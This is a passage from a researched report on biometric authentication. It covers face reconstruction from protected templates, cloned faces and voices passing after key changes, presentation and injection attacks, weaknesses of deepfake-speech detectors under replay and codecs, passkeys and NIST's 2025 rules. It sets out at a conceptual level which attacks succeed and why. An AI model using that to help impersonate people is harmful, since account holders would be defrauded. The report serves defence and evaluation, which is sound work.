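| Rebuilt from an MLP-Hash template | 77.5% | 24.5% |

RepVGG, the weaker recogniser, also rejected many real photographs. It accepted pictures rebuilt from encrypted and BioHashing templates almost as often as real ones. MLP-Hash gave better protection but still failed often. The researchers bypassed the camera and fed the pictures directly into systems without template protection, so these rates show how much of a person's identity can be recovered. A complete login system might accept fewer of the pictures.

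In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained a small network to translate one system's embeddings into those that an existing face generator accepts. The generator then drew a realistic portrait in under three seconds. Four other recognition models accepted portraits made from one model's unprotected embeddings 66% to 99% of the time, at a lenient false acceptance rate of 1%. This supports Europol's warning that data stolen from one system can help an attack on another. The attack also recovered the general structure of a face from half an embedding, so splitting an unprotected embedding between two servers is a weak defence.

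The portraits passed 55% to 82% of the time against embeddings protected with MLP-Hash and 6% to 50% of the time against those protected with PolyProtect. But Han and colleagues used the same key for everyone with MLP-Hash and a different key for each person with PolyProtect. A network can learn one transform far more easily than a thousand, so the keys may explain more of the gap than the methods do.

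All of these success rates are for faces. Voice embeddings may be vulnerable in a similar way, because many cloning systems already generate speech from a speaker embedding. A thief would still have to convert the stolen embedding into the kind the cloning system uses, and the results for faces do not show how well that would work.

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a protected template without the key or the database, using only whether login attempts succeed or fail. The recovered template is almost exact, and the resulting face images pass the system more than 98% of the time. Encrypting the template does not prevent this, because the attacker can still see whether each attempt succeeded. Limiting the number of attempts should make the attack harder.

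### Whether outsiders can check the claims

In 2021, most claims about template protection were difficult to check. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021) reviewed 46 papers in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* and found that only eight linked to code for reproducing the work. Most claims about irreversibility and unlinkability relied on theory or a brief assertion rather than an experiment.

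The newer studies are better about sharing code. Melzi and colleagues, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, and Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues all published theirs. Stragapede and colleagues promised to do the same, although privacy agreements prevent them from sharing the Ethiopian and Ghanaian data. But each of these four studies shares at least one author with the 2021 survey, so they are weak evidence that the rest of the field has followed the survey's advice.

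### Why a clone passes under the new key too

Even if a scheme passes all of these tests, it does not stop an impostor who has a good copy of someone's face or voice. A thief would learn nothing from the stolen database, and the operator could give everyone a new template, but the system would still transform whatever its camera or microphone picked up, including the copy.

Suppose the later sample in the BioHashing example came from a clone. Under the old key it gives the code 1011, which matches the stored template. The operator then changes the key and enrols the person again, so the stored code becomes 0000. The clone now also gives 0000, so the impostor gets in again. The impostor does not have to know either key, because the system applies them.

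This clone is unusually good, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the enrolled sample. The clones in the voice experiment by Hong and colleagues averaged between 0.56 and 0.68. By the conversion given earlier, a clone with a similarity of 0.65 would differ from the stored code in about 27% of its bits on average. An operator who would accept a similarity of 0.60 tolerates a difference of about 30%, so such a clone will usually pass. Drawing a new key does not change the average, because the conversion depends only on the angle between the two samples. The actual share of differing bits varies a little from key to key, so a new key may by chance reject a mediocre clone or admit one that failed before.

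Other forms of template protection have the same limit. Whatever key is used, each must accept the rightful user's next sample, which is never identical to the last, so each also accepts a clone that falls within the permitted variation.

In the fuzzy commitment example, a clone that produced the bits 100 would release the key, just as the rightful user's sample did. Homomorphic encryption is designed to give the same score as an ordinary comparison, even for a clone. Switching to another face model makes the old embedding useless, but the new model will compute a new embedding from the copied face. The face swaps by Bondurant and colleagues also worked against a second recognition network.

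After a breach, an operator can replace a stolen template with one made under a new key. But if the thief has rebuilt a good likeness of the face from the old template, the operator cannot withdraw that picture, and it may match the new template.

### When the user holds the key

The exception is a system in which the user keeps the key on a separate device, as in the original BioHashing scheme, which Melzi and colleagues describe as a two-factor method. An impostor who has the clone but not the device has to guess the key. In the example, if the service still stores 1011 and the impostor guesses the vectors of the new key, the clone gives 0000, and the login fails because three of the four bits are wrong. In a long code, a random guess at the key would get about half the bits wrong.

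*On the efficiency of the transformation-based template protection algorithms* (Maaref, 2025) treats stolen biometric data and a stolen token as separate test scenarios. A scheme can do well in both and still fail against an impostor who has both the token and a copy of the face or voice.

When a cloned face or voice fails because the attacker lacks the user's token, the device provides the protection. It works even if the user's face is widely public, and the user can replace the device if it is stolen. If the operator instead stores the keys on its own server and applies them to every login, an attacker needs only the clone.

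### Where template protection is worth having

Template protection helps when a thief copies a database but not its keys. The thief cannot easily turn the templates into faces or submit them to another service, and the operator can replace them. For this to work, the operator has to store the keys separately and, in case they leak too, choose a method that has withstood attackers who had the keys.

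Template protection also makes it harder to match people across databases. If a clinic and an employer use different keys, someone who obtains both sets of templates cannot simply compare them to find out which employees are patients. People benefit even if their faces are already public, because where they have enrolled can still be kept secret.

Template protection would be less help to someone facing a soldier with a captured scanner. If the device still works and contains the keys, the soldier can make the person look into the camera, and the device will transform the face and report a match.

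The benefit also depends on the trait. An attacker has little reason to rebuild a broadcaster's face or voice from a template, but a leaked database may be their best source for irises and fingerprints.

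## Detecting a copied face or voice at the moment of use

Changing a template does not stop a good clone, so an operator that accepts faces or voices has to detect the copy while someone is using it. The available detection methods depend on where the fake enters the system.

In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows or plays a fake to the real camera or microphone. The fake may be a printed photograph, a video on a tablet, a silicone mask, or audio from a loudspeaker held to a phone. In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the camera's or microphone's output with a fake signal, often using a virtual camera or a smartphone emulator, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. A virtual camera is a program that looks like a webcam to the browser but plays whatever its user chooses, including a live face swap.

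Good defences against presentation attacks can push attackers towards injection. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, says the best systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera (talk reported in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*). Injection is also easier to repeat on a large scale, while presentation attacks are mostly manual, according to experts in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

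A system that passes a test for one kind of attack may fail completely against the other. An injected file contains no traces of paper, glass or silicone for software to find, and software that only looks for virtual cameras will accept a mask in front of an ordinary webcam.

### Looking for a living face

*Liveness detection* checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. Some systems examine texture, since paper and screens reproduce skin imperfectly. Others look for depth, because the nose shifts relative to the cheeks when a real head turns but not when someone tilts a flat photograph. Systems can also look for blinks, small facial movements or the faint colour changes that a pulse produces in the skin.

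A live face swap can get past several of these checks because it keeps the attacker's real blinks and expressions. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that deepfakes rarely fool physical authentication systems but can fool online ones, even those that check for blinking and tiny muscle movements. A depth sensor helps only if the service can verify that the depth data came from the sensor.

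In *challenge and response*, the system prompts the user to do something the attacker could not have recorded in advance, such as turning the head or reading out random digits. This stops an old video, but it is less effective against a live face swap, which follows the attacker's movements, or a voice clone, which can speak any digits. Asking the user to cover part of the face or turn to full profile works better against face swaps, which currently handle both poorly, though that may not last.

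*Active illumination* is a challenge that requires no action from the user. The phone's screen flashes colours in a random order, and the software checks that the light on the face changes in step and falls as it would on a solid head. A prerecorded video shows the wrong colours. A live face swap is harder to catch because the screen lights the attacker's real face correctly, and some of that light may remain in the swapped video.

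### Checking where the picture comes from

Services can also examine the camera instead of the picture. In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, a company that develops remote face recognition, describe a method for doing this in a web browser.

During a login, the web page requests various resolutions and frame rates from the camera, including odd ones such as a picture 11 pixels high. A physical camera usually takes a moment to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one changes only software. Virtual cameras also sometimes report a change they have not made. In one pair of sessions, the physical camera took more than fifty times as long as the virtual one for four of the six changes. No single sign is reliable on every device, so the researchers trained a model to combine the signs, using data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks.

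The table shows what happened as they made the system stricter.

| Virtual cameras missed | Real users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues conclude that the check could screen users without much inconvenience, but this is hard to square with its rejecting one real user in seven even at the most lenient setting. Their argument for using it as one of several layers is stronger. If a second, independent check performed equally well, the two together would miss 1% of attacks and reject 27% of real users, compared with 68% for a single check at that level of security. A 27% rejection rate is still far too high for most services. The researchers say that training on more data noticeably improved the results, but they give no figures.

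The method also works only against virtual cameras. An attacker who overwrites the video stream at a later stage does not trigger it, and a skilled attacker could fake the camera's responses.

*Sensor attestation* would be a stronger defence. A chip in the camera signs the video with a secret key, and the service checks the signature, so an attacker cannot substitute another file without failing the check. This is technically possible, but the experts Biometric Update quotes do not expect it to become mandatory soon, and many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection. Attestation also proves only that a real camera recorded the video, so a video of someone wearing a mask would still carry a valid signature.

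### What the certificates cover

Laboratories test defences against presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3. They test each system with fakes and real users, and report two error rates. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system classifies as real people. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of real people that it classifies as attacks. Laboratories report the APCER separately for each type of fake, because an average could hide one that nearly always works. The standard defines how to measure these rates but does not set pass marks. Other bodies do that, such as NIST for US federal logins.

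Standards for detecting injection attacks are newer. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024, according to its catalogue entry for *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). CEN/TS 18099 was still the only formal specification in use in mid-2026. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in June 2026, as Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports. A European standard for identity proofing, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires injection testing.

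ISO/IEC 25456, an international standard based on the European one, was still a working draft in mid-2026, and ISO plans to publish it in 2027. Its scope, given in ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, leaves presentation attacks to the older standard, so a laboratory can certify a product under one without testing it under the other. The scope also excludes evaluating secure chips, so passing would not show that an attested camera protects its key.

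A buyer can easily mistake a broader certificate for one that covers everything. ISO (2025) revised ISO/IEC 19792, a general standard for evaluating biometric security. The standard covers presentation attacks but not communication channels, which an injected signal may travel through. ISO has also approved a project specifically on deepfakes, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*, but it is at an early stage.

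### Listening for synthetic speech

On an ordinary phone call, a bank cannot inspect the caller's microphone or flash colours at them, so it depends much more on the sound itself. Software for detecting fake speech is usually a classifier trained on real and synthetic speech. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. A large network already trained on ordinary speech turns the recording into a sequence of numbers. A second step condenses the sequence into one list, and a small network converts that list into a probability that the speech is fake. The classifier learns which flaws to look for from its training data, so it may learn flaws that only the generators in that data have.

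The best-known public test is ASVspoof 5. A paper of the same name (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports on entries from 53 teams. The main test set has 138,688 real recordings and 542,086 fakes, made using 16 attacks that were not in the training data. Some of the fakes contain noise designed to mislead detectors. Other fakes and some of the real recordings have gone through codecs, which compress sound for storage or transmission.

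The usual measure is again the equal error rate (EER), here the point where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings wrongly flagged. On ASVspoof 5, a standard baseline detector called AASIST had an EER of 29.1%, and the best challenge entry had 2.6%. Lin and colleagues have since reached 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report 0.14% for their company's commercial detector, which made 521 errors on the whole test set.

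This is rapid progress, but the test has not changed since 2024, so its fakes cannot include voices from newer systems such as Qwen3-TTS. An overall error rate can also hide poor performance against particular attacks. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification* has an overall EER of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, but its results range from 0.5% on the easiest attack to 7.7% on the hardest. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 detectors on 14 test sets and found that none was best on all of them.

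The EER also makes a detector look somewhat better than it will be in use, because testers find the threshold after seeing the correct answers, while a bank has to choose one beforehand. At the organisers' preset threshold, the ASVspoof 5 entry that best separated real from fake speech did no better than a system that gave every recording the same answer. Its scores were on the wrong scale, which a simple formula largely fixed. A buyer should therefore ask for error rates at the threshold the product will use.

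### New generators, codecs and phone lines

Detectors often do much worse on speech that differs from their training data. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested AASIST, a detector trained on clean recordings, on new attacks and then on the same attacks over a phone line. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detectors on real and fake clips of 180 public figures, collected from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. Selvarajan and colleagues ran their detector on the same clips. Wang and colleagues tested four of the best ASVspoof 5 entries on older ASVspoof sets and on clips of celebrities and politicians.

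| Detector | Standard test | EER | Harder test | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Clean recordings | 1.7% | New attacks | 23.7% |
| AASIST | Clean recordings | 1.7% | New attacks over a phone line | 46.7% |
| XLSR+AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | Social media | 49.4% |
| Four ASVspoof 5 entries | ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% | Older sets and public figures | 6.9–26.6% |
| ARCAS 290M | ASVspoof 5 | 0.14% | Social media | 11.1% |

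Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so two of these detectors had become almost useless. Some labels on the social media clips are uncertain, because Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if its uploader said so or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker. Uncertain labels can hardly explain a rise from 0.15% to 49.4%.

Training a detector on degraded speech can reduce the errors that phone lines cause. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on speech altered with noise, echoes, nine kinds of codec and the gaps that lost data leave in internet calls. Its equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof 5 was 1.4%, compared with 17.8% when they used only a common method of simulating noise and distortion. Selvarajan's detector had an EER of 0.13% on speech compressed as in an older mobile call. A bank can therefore fix much of the problem by choosing a detector trained for its own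 phone lines, but it still has to test for conditions that the developers did not foresee.

Replay is one such condition, and an attacker needs no expertise to use it. Selvarajan's detector caught 99.8% of clones in their original digital form, but only 57.6% after someone played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. Distance also affected detection, and the detector caught 44% when the recorder was 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker. A presentation attack can therefore hide traces that would reveal a cloned voice in an injected file.

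Short edits are even harder to find. When less than a tenth of a clip was synthetic, the detector caught 4% of the fakes in one collection and 2.4% in another. This weakness matters little when a caller's whole voice is cloned, but it matters a great deal when someone has changed "do not" to "do" in a recording.

Lowering the threshold would not recover many of these misses. On the social media clips, half of the fakes the detector missed scored 0.007 or less on a scale where 1 means certainly fake, which means it rated them as almost certainly real.

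Codecs based on neural networks leave traces much like those of speech generators. Selvarajan's detector caught about a third of recordings in which one word was synthetic, but all of them once the entire file had gone through such a codec, because it was responding to the codec rather than the edit. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that training on codec-processed speech labelled as fake can lead a detector to classify compressed speech as forged. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that some codecs instead hide the signs of a fake. If phone services adopt neural codecs widely, genuine calls will carry some of the traces that detectors now rely on.

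### The vendors' case and the sceptics' reply

Vendors can fairly say that detection stops many attacks with little inconvenience to customers, who need no new device and don't have to enrol again when the software improves. Crude attacks, such as showing a photograph on a screen, are also the ones that anyone can attempt. Selvarajan and colleagues report that their detector caught 99.6% of about 4.8 million fully synthetic or resynthesised recordings, with no adjustment for individual tests. They argue that calls to a contact centre are more like these recordings than like the hard cases.

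Sceptics reply that criminals, unlike a fixed test set, can try several cloning tools and keep using the one that works. Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector, and Wang and colleagues still consider generalisation unsolved. When detectors stop presentation attacks, attackers can also just switch to injection, as Carta described.

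Sceptics rightly point out that a passed check does not prove who is calling. Detection is still worth using, but not as the only safeguard. Selvarajan and colleagues describe a detector's score as one signal in a wider review, and Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say that virtual-camera detection is not enough by itself.

### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are clones. Its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of real callers. That gives 95 true alarms and 19,998 false ones, so the chance that a flagged call is a clone is

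95 / (95 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%,

or about one in 200. The alarm is still informative. Before it, the odds that a given call was a clone were 1 to 9,999, and now they are about 1 to 210. They have risen by a factor of 47.5, which is 95% divided by 2%. But they started so low that the caller is still almost certainly genuine.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Selvarajan's detector wrongly flagged 0.16% of real recordings on ASVspoof 5 and caught nearly all the fakes. At those rates, the bank would get about 1,600 false alarms and 100 true ones, so one alarm in 17 would be real. On the social media clips, the same detector flagged 4.3% of real speech and caught 79% of fakes. At those rates, only about one alarm in 540 would be real. The bank cannot know which figure is closer to its own until it has tested the detector on its own calls.

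Errors may also affect some customers more than others. In one set of recordings in eight languages, the detector flagged 22.3% of real Polish speech and less than 5% of real speech in every other language. A bank that blocked every flagged call would lock out many genuine Polish-speaking customers.

The number of voice checks is also growing, and Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, cites a forecast of almost 5.5 billion a year by 2028. If nearly all the callers were genuine, a 2% false alarm rate would mean about 110 million wrongly flagged calls a year.

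A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the bank also flags callers who want to send money to a new account from an unfamiliar phone number, and that this describes 80% of the clones but only 1% of real callers. Both signals would then flag 76 clones and about 200 real callers, so more than a quarter of the calls flagged by both would be clones. However, requiring both signals would miss 24 clones, compared with 5 for the detector alone. Two speech detectors trained on similar data would help less, because they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

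The bank also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Blocking every flagged call would turn away thousands of real customers, and asking an employee to listen adds little, since people often mistake clones for real voices. Asking the caller to confirm in the bank's app before any money moves makes more sense, because an impostor who has only the voice cannot do it. This usually takes a real customer less than a minute.

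## Logging in with a replaceable key instead of a biometric

A banking app can confirm a payment without checking anyone's face or voice, because the phone can hold a cryptographic key and prove to the bank that it does. A *passkey* is such a key used in place of a password. Logging in with a passkey can look like a biometric login, since people often unlock the key with their face or fingerprint. But the website checks a signature made with the key and never receives the face or fingerprint.

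Passkeys follow FIDO2, a set of specifications from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. Websites and browsers use the part called WebAuthn, which is also an official web standard.

### How a passkey login works

To create a passkey, the user's phone or computer generates a private key and a matching public key for one website. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the website, which stores it with the account. A later login goes as follows:

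1. The website sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser passes on the website's address, and the phone looks for a key that it made for that address.
3. The phone asks for a PIN, a face or a fingerprint to unlock the private key. It compares the face or fingerprint with a template stored on the phone.
4. The phone signs the challenge with the private key and sends back the signature, with a marker showing that the user passed the local check.
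5. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets the user in.

The signature method RSA shows the last two steps with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the challenge 2, the phone raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

2⁷ mod 33 = 128 mod 33 = 29.

The website raises the signature to the third power and again keeps the remainder:

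29³ mod 33 = 24,389 mod 33 = 2.

The result equals the challenge, so whoever signed it had the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and many passkeys use elliptic curves instead of RSA.

Because the challenge changes every time, an attacker gains nothing by recording a signature and sending it again. NIST requires challenges of at least 64 bits for this reason. The address in the second step protects against fake websites. A copy of a bank's login page has a different address from the real one, so the phone finds no key for it, even if the user notices nothing wrong. One-time codes lack this protection. Unlike a passkey, a six-digit code can be read out over the phone, so a caller with a cloned voice can talk someone into revealing it and type it into the real website a few seconds later.

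A remote attacker cannot log in with even a perfect copy of the user's face. The website checks only a signature made with the user's key, and the camera that could unlock that key is on the phone the user carries.

Some apps look the same but send a picture of the face to a server, which compares it with its own template. Everything said earlier about clones and stolen templates applies to those apps.

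### Replacing a lost key

If the phone goes missing, the website deletes the public key and the user enrols a new one from another device. In the example, the website might replace (33, 3) with (55, 3), whose private key is 27. A thief who still has the old private key can sign the challenge 2 and get 29, as before. But the website now calculates 29³ mod 55, gets 24 instead of 2, and refuses the login. The user can unlock the new key with the same face that unlocked the old one.

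People cannot change their fingerprints or irises. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, a commentary on the 2017 edition of its rules, describes a solution in which each biometric works only with a particular device. When someone suspects misuse, the service cancels the device instead of the biometric. Reissuing a cancelable template does not stop a cloned biometric, but after a passkey is replaced, a remote attacker needs the new private key as well as the clone.

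NIST's current rules make it easy to cancel a lost key. Someone who has lost a phone needs only one factor, such as a password, to report it. NIST reasons that leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. It also wants services to encourage users to keep at least two ways of logging in. Users who lose their only one have to go through account recovery, which may again involve a check of their face or voice.

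Revoking passkeys can be inconvenient for someone with many accounts. Each website has its own key, so there is no single list of withdrawn passkeys like the one a certificate issuer can publish for every service to check. Someone who loses passkeys for forty websites may have to remove them one website at a time.

### What NIST lets biometrics do

NIST's authentication rules, SP 800-63B-4, give biometrics much the same limited role. The final version came out in July 2025, after almost four years of work, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025).

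The NIST rules apply to people who log in to US government systems over a network. They do not cover national security systems or entry to buildings. Private organisations may follow them voluntarily, so the rules do not prevent a bank from continuing to recognise its customers by voice. The documents use "SHALL" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations, and several of the rules on biometrics are only recommendations.

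A service may use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as the user's phone or security key. It must always offer an alternative that does not involve biometrics.

A biometric system's false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. Testers must consider sex and skin tone where these affect the results. A face system with an overall rate of 1 in 20,000 would fail if its rate for dark-skinned women were 1 in 5,000. The operator cannot set a stricter threshold for that group alone, because the rules require one fixed threshold for everybody. Making it stricter for all users would cause the system to reject more legitimate users. NIST recommends keeping the rate of such rejections, called the false non-match rate, below 5%.

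NIST requires presentation attack detection for face systems but only recommends it for fingerprint and iris systems. NIST also recommends that a system accept fewer than 7% of impostors' fakes in testing.

Under NIST's rules, biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used", so an agency cannot accept a voice even to unlock a key on the user's own phone. NIST gives no separate reason for this, but the most likely one is that recordings are easy to find and clones are cheap to make. The ban covers only software that compares voices for a login. It does not stop an official from trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and agencies can still send login codes by phone call, with restrictions.

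NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device because a central system can be attacked on a larger scale. Someone who learns to fool a central face check can try thousands of accounts from one place, whereas someone attacking local checks has to steal each phone. An agency that compares biometrics centrally must authenticate the camera or device before taking the picture and send the data over an encrypted channel.

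### NIST's reasons

NIST explains these limits partly by noting, as discussed earlier, that the FMR does not account for deliberate impersonation and that faces, fingerprints and irises are not secrets. It adds that biometric comparison gives only a probability, whereas a password or key is either right or wrong, and that biometrics carry privacy risks, especially in central databases.

The remaining reason is that few template protection products are available. NIST writes that these schemes can revoke "biometric characteristics", but they replace only the template. Agencies would therefore still need to require a physical device even if such products were common.

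An agency also cannot always check that its users' devices meet these standards. Some devices can send a signed statement of their manufacturer and capabilities, called an *attestation*, but consumer devices often don't. NIST tells agencies not to reject passkeys from the public for lacking an attestation, since people might switch to text-message codes, which are easier to steal. The marker in a passkey login shows that the phone verified its user, but not necessarily whether it used a PIN, a face or a fingerprint, or how good the sensor was. When members of the public use their own phones, agencies therefore largely have to trust the manufacturer to meet the accuracy rules.

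### What is new and what predates generative AI

The main idea behind the 2025 rules predates deepfakes. An earlier edition of the same guidance, *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2013), did not accept a biometric as proof of identity in a remote login, because a biometric is not a secret. It did allow a biometric to unlock a device that held a secret. Its example was a piece of hardware that contained a cryptographic key and was unlocked with a fingerprint, so an impostor would have to steal the hardware and copy the fingerprint. A passkey on a phone with a fingerprint sensor works in essentially the same way.

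The table compares three later versions, using NIST's 2017 edition, NIST's draft of August 2024 and the final text.

| Rule | 2017 | 2024 draft | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical authenticator as well | Required | Required | Required |
| Non-biometric alternative | Not required | Required | Required |
| Highest false match rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 for every group |
| Presentation attack detection | Recommended | Recommended | Required for faces |
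| Fakes accepted in testing (recommended limit) | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Comparison by voice | No ban | No ban | Banned |
| Template protection for central comparison | Required | Not required | Not required |

The 10% limit is not strictly comparable with the later ones, because in 2017 it applied separately to each type of attack.

The voice ban and the requirement to detect fake faces appeared only after the August 2024 draft, when voice cloning from short clips was already widespread. Cloning may have prompted these changes, but attack detection had been under discussion for years. The 2017 edition noted that NIST was considering making it mandatory, and Pomcor's *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics* (2017) urged NIST to do so immediately rather than in a future edition. Pomcor also described the 2017 draft as giving biometrics a much larger scope than before, so NIST has not moved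 steadily away from them.

NIST has loosened some of its rules. The 2017 edition required agencies that compared biometrics centrally to use templates they could revoke. The final 2025 text calls only for appropriate controls, such as encryption and limits on access, so an agency that follows the current rules may be unable to make the stolen templates useless if a central database leaks. The 2017 edition also barred software authenticators from helping users copy a private key to several devices, which the 2025 edition allows for all but the most sensitive logins.

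Well before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, federal logins had moved from using biometrics as remote proof of identity to using them to unlock a key on the user's device. Cloning has made that approach more important, particularly for private companies that still compare faces or voices on their own servers.

### What vendors and privacy groups wanted

FaceTec (2024), which sells face recognition, asked NIST for stricter rules. It wanted attack detection to be mandatory, as the draft rules on identity proofing already required. It also wanted the recommended 15% limit on accepted fakes replaced with a required 0%, arguing that systems will accept more fakes as attacks develop. NIST made attack detection mandatory for faces and cut the limit by about half, but kept the limit as a recommendation. No laboratory could confirm a rate of exactly zero, because a system that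 stops all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true acceptance rate of about 1%.

iProov, another vendor, objected to the principle that two login factors must be of different types. In its comments on the 2024 draft, it argued that an operator can store face and fingerprint data separately, so that a breach of one leaves the other safe, and that liveness detection would catch a thief who tried to use a copy. It added that a robber who takes someone's phone and threatens them can get both the device and the PIN.

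The point about robbery is fair, but a robber can also make the owner look into the camera. The argument about separate databases works for leaked fingerprints but applies much less to faces, because attackers can get those from the internet without breaking into any database. If a service accepted a face and a fingerprint with no device, its security would depend entirely on detecting fakes, and detectors often do worse against new attacks.

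iProov also complained, about the rules for identity proofing, that the best detection software changes three or four times a week while a laboratory typically needs 30 days for a test. The same problem affects logins. A certificate may describe software that the vendor has since replaced, so there is something to be said for iProov's proposal that vendors test every update themselves and let outside experts audit the process. But this gives buyers less independent evidence about the software that they are actually using.

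Two American civil liberties organisations wanted to go further than NIST eventually did. Commenting on an earlier draft about identity proofing, EPIC and ACLU (2023) recommended checking biometrics on the user's device instead of repeatedly collecting them over the internet. They expected remote checks to become an arms race between detectors and generators, with new obstacles for honest users at every round. They also warned that the more biometric data governments collect, the more they can use for surveillance.

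EPIC and the ACLU also urged NIST to discourage agencies from using voiceprints. They cited the journalist Joseph Cox, who had used an AI-generated voice to get into his own bank account, and another journalist who had fooled an Australian government agency's voice check. Two years later, NIST banned voice comparison for logins.

On-device checks cannot do everything these groups wanted. A phone can confirm that the person holding it is someone who enrolled on it, but it cannot establish that person's legal name, so a service needs other evidence of who someone is when they open an account.

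### How widely people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May 2026 that people were using 5 billion passkeys worldwide. Its estimate had been more than 3 billion in 2025 (Mobile ID World, *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*) and over 4 billion earlier in 2026 (FIDO Alliance, *Passkey champions to develop certification profile as focus turns to digital credentials*). In 2016, the alliance had certified just over 100 products, according to its marketing chief, Shamas (2026).

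These are numbers of keys, and one person may have dozens, since every website needs its own. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that in a survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 90% had heard of passkeys and 75% had enabled at least one, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The interviews took place online and so missed the people least likely to have a suitable device, a more serious problem that the margin does not cover. The alliance also promotes passkeys, so its figures are best read as a sign of rapid growth.

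A passkey adds convenience but little security if the account also accepts a password or a texted code, because an attacker can choose that instead. Services still need some other way in for when passkey sign-ins fail. Companies in the FIDO Alliance (2025) index saw 93% of passkey sign-ins succeed, so about one in fourteen failed. Nine companies supplied data for the index, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal, and all of them have far more engineers than most websites do. NIST requires agencies to offer the public a login that resists fake websites wherever they demand two factors, but does not require people to use it.

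### Copied keys

Most people want their passkeys on more than one device and want to keep them if they lose a phone. Services such as a phone maker's cloud therefore copy, or sync, the private keys between a user's devices. This makes the cloud account a target, because an attacker who takes it over may be able to copy all the user's passkeys to the attacker's own phone. The danger is greatest when the provider accepts weak evidence of identity before letting someone back into a locked account.

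NIST allows synced keys if the provider stores them only in encrypted form and protects access with two-factor authentication. It recommends encrypting them with a secret that the user controls, which would protect the keys even from someone who broke into the provider's systems. For its highest security level, NIST requires a key that cannot leave its hardware. Such a key is safe from a cloud breach but is lost if the device is lost, so the user needs a second key on a separate device.

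Some services also let users share passkeys, for instance so that a couple can use one account. NIST advises agencies to assume that any synced passkey may have been shared. If a relationship ends badly, a person who has given their partner a copy of the key has to remove that key from the website, just as if a stranger had stolen it.

### Stolen phones

A thief who steals the phone still has to unlock the key. NIST requires this step to be separate from unlocking the phone, so stealing a phone that is already unlocked is normally not enough. But the phone may accept the same PIN for both, and a thief who has seen the owner enter it can then unlock both and log in as the owner.

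A random four-digit PIN protects fairly well against a thief who has to guess it. NIST allows no more than ten wrong attempts, which gives the thief a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. It recommends six digits, which would reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000. It also recommends a list of forbidden PINs, because many people choose something like 123456.

A fake face may give the thief better odds. A system with attack detection may allow ten failed attempts before it starts imposing delays. If it accepts 7% of fakes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

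1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

At the 15% limit in the 2024 draft, it would have been about 80%. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts with the same mask are not fully independent, and a mask that fails once will often fail again. Still, a determined thief with the phone and a good likeness has a real chance of getting in, so the owner should cancel the key quickly. One advantage of a biometric over a PIN is that nobody can learn it by looking over the owner's shoulder.

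An attacker can use a passkey without stealing the device. Malicious software on the computer can pass the attacker's login challenge to the key and send back the signature. Requiring the user to touch a button or enter a PIN for every login makes this harder, though the user may not notice which login they are approving.

### People without a suitable device

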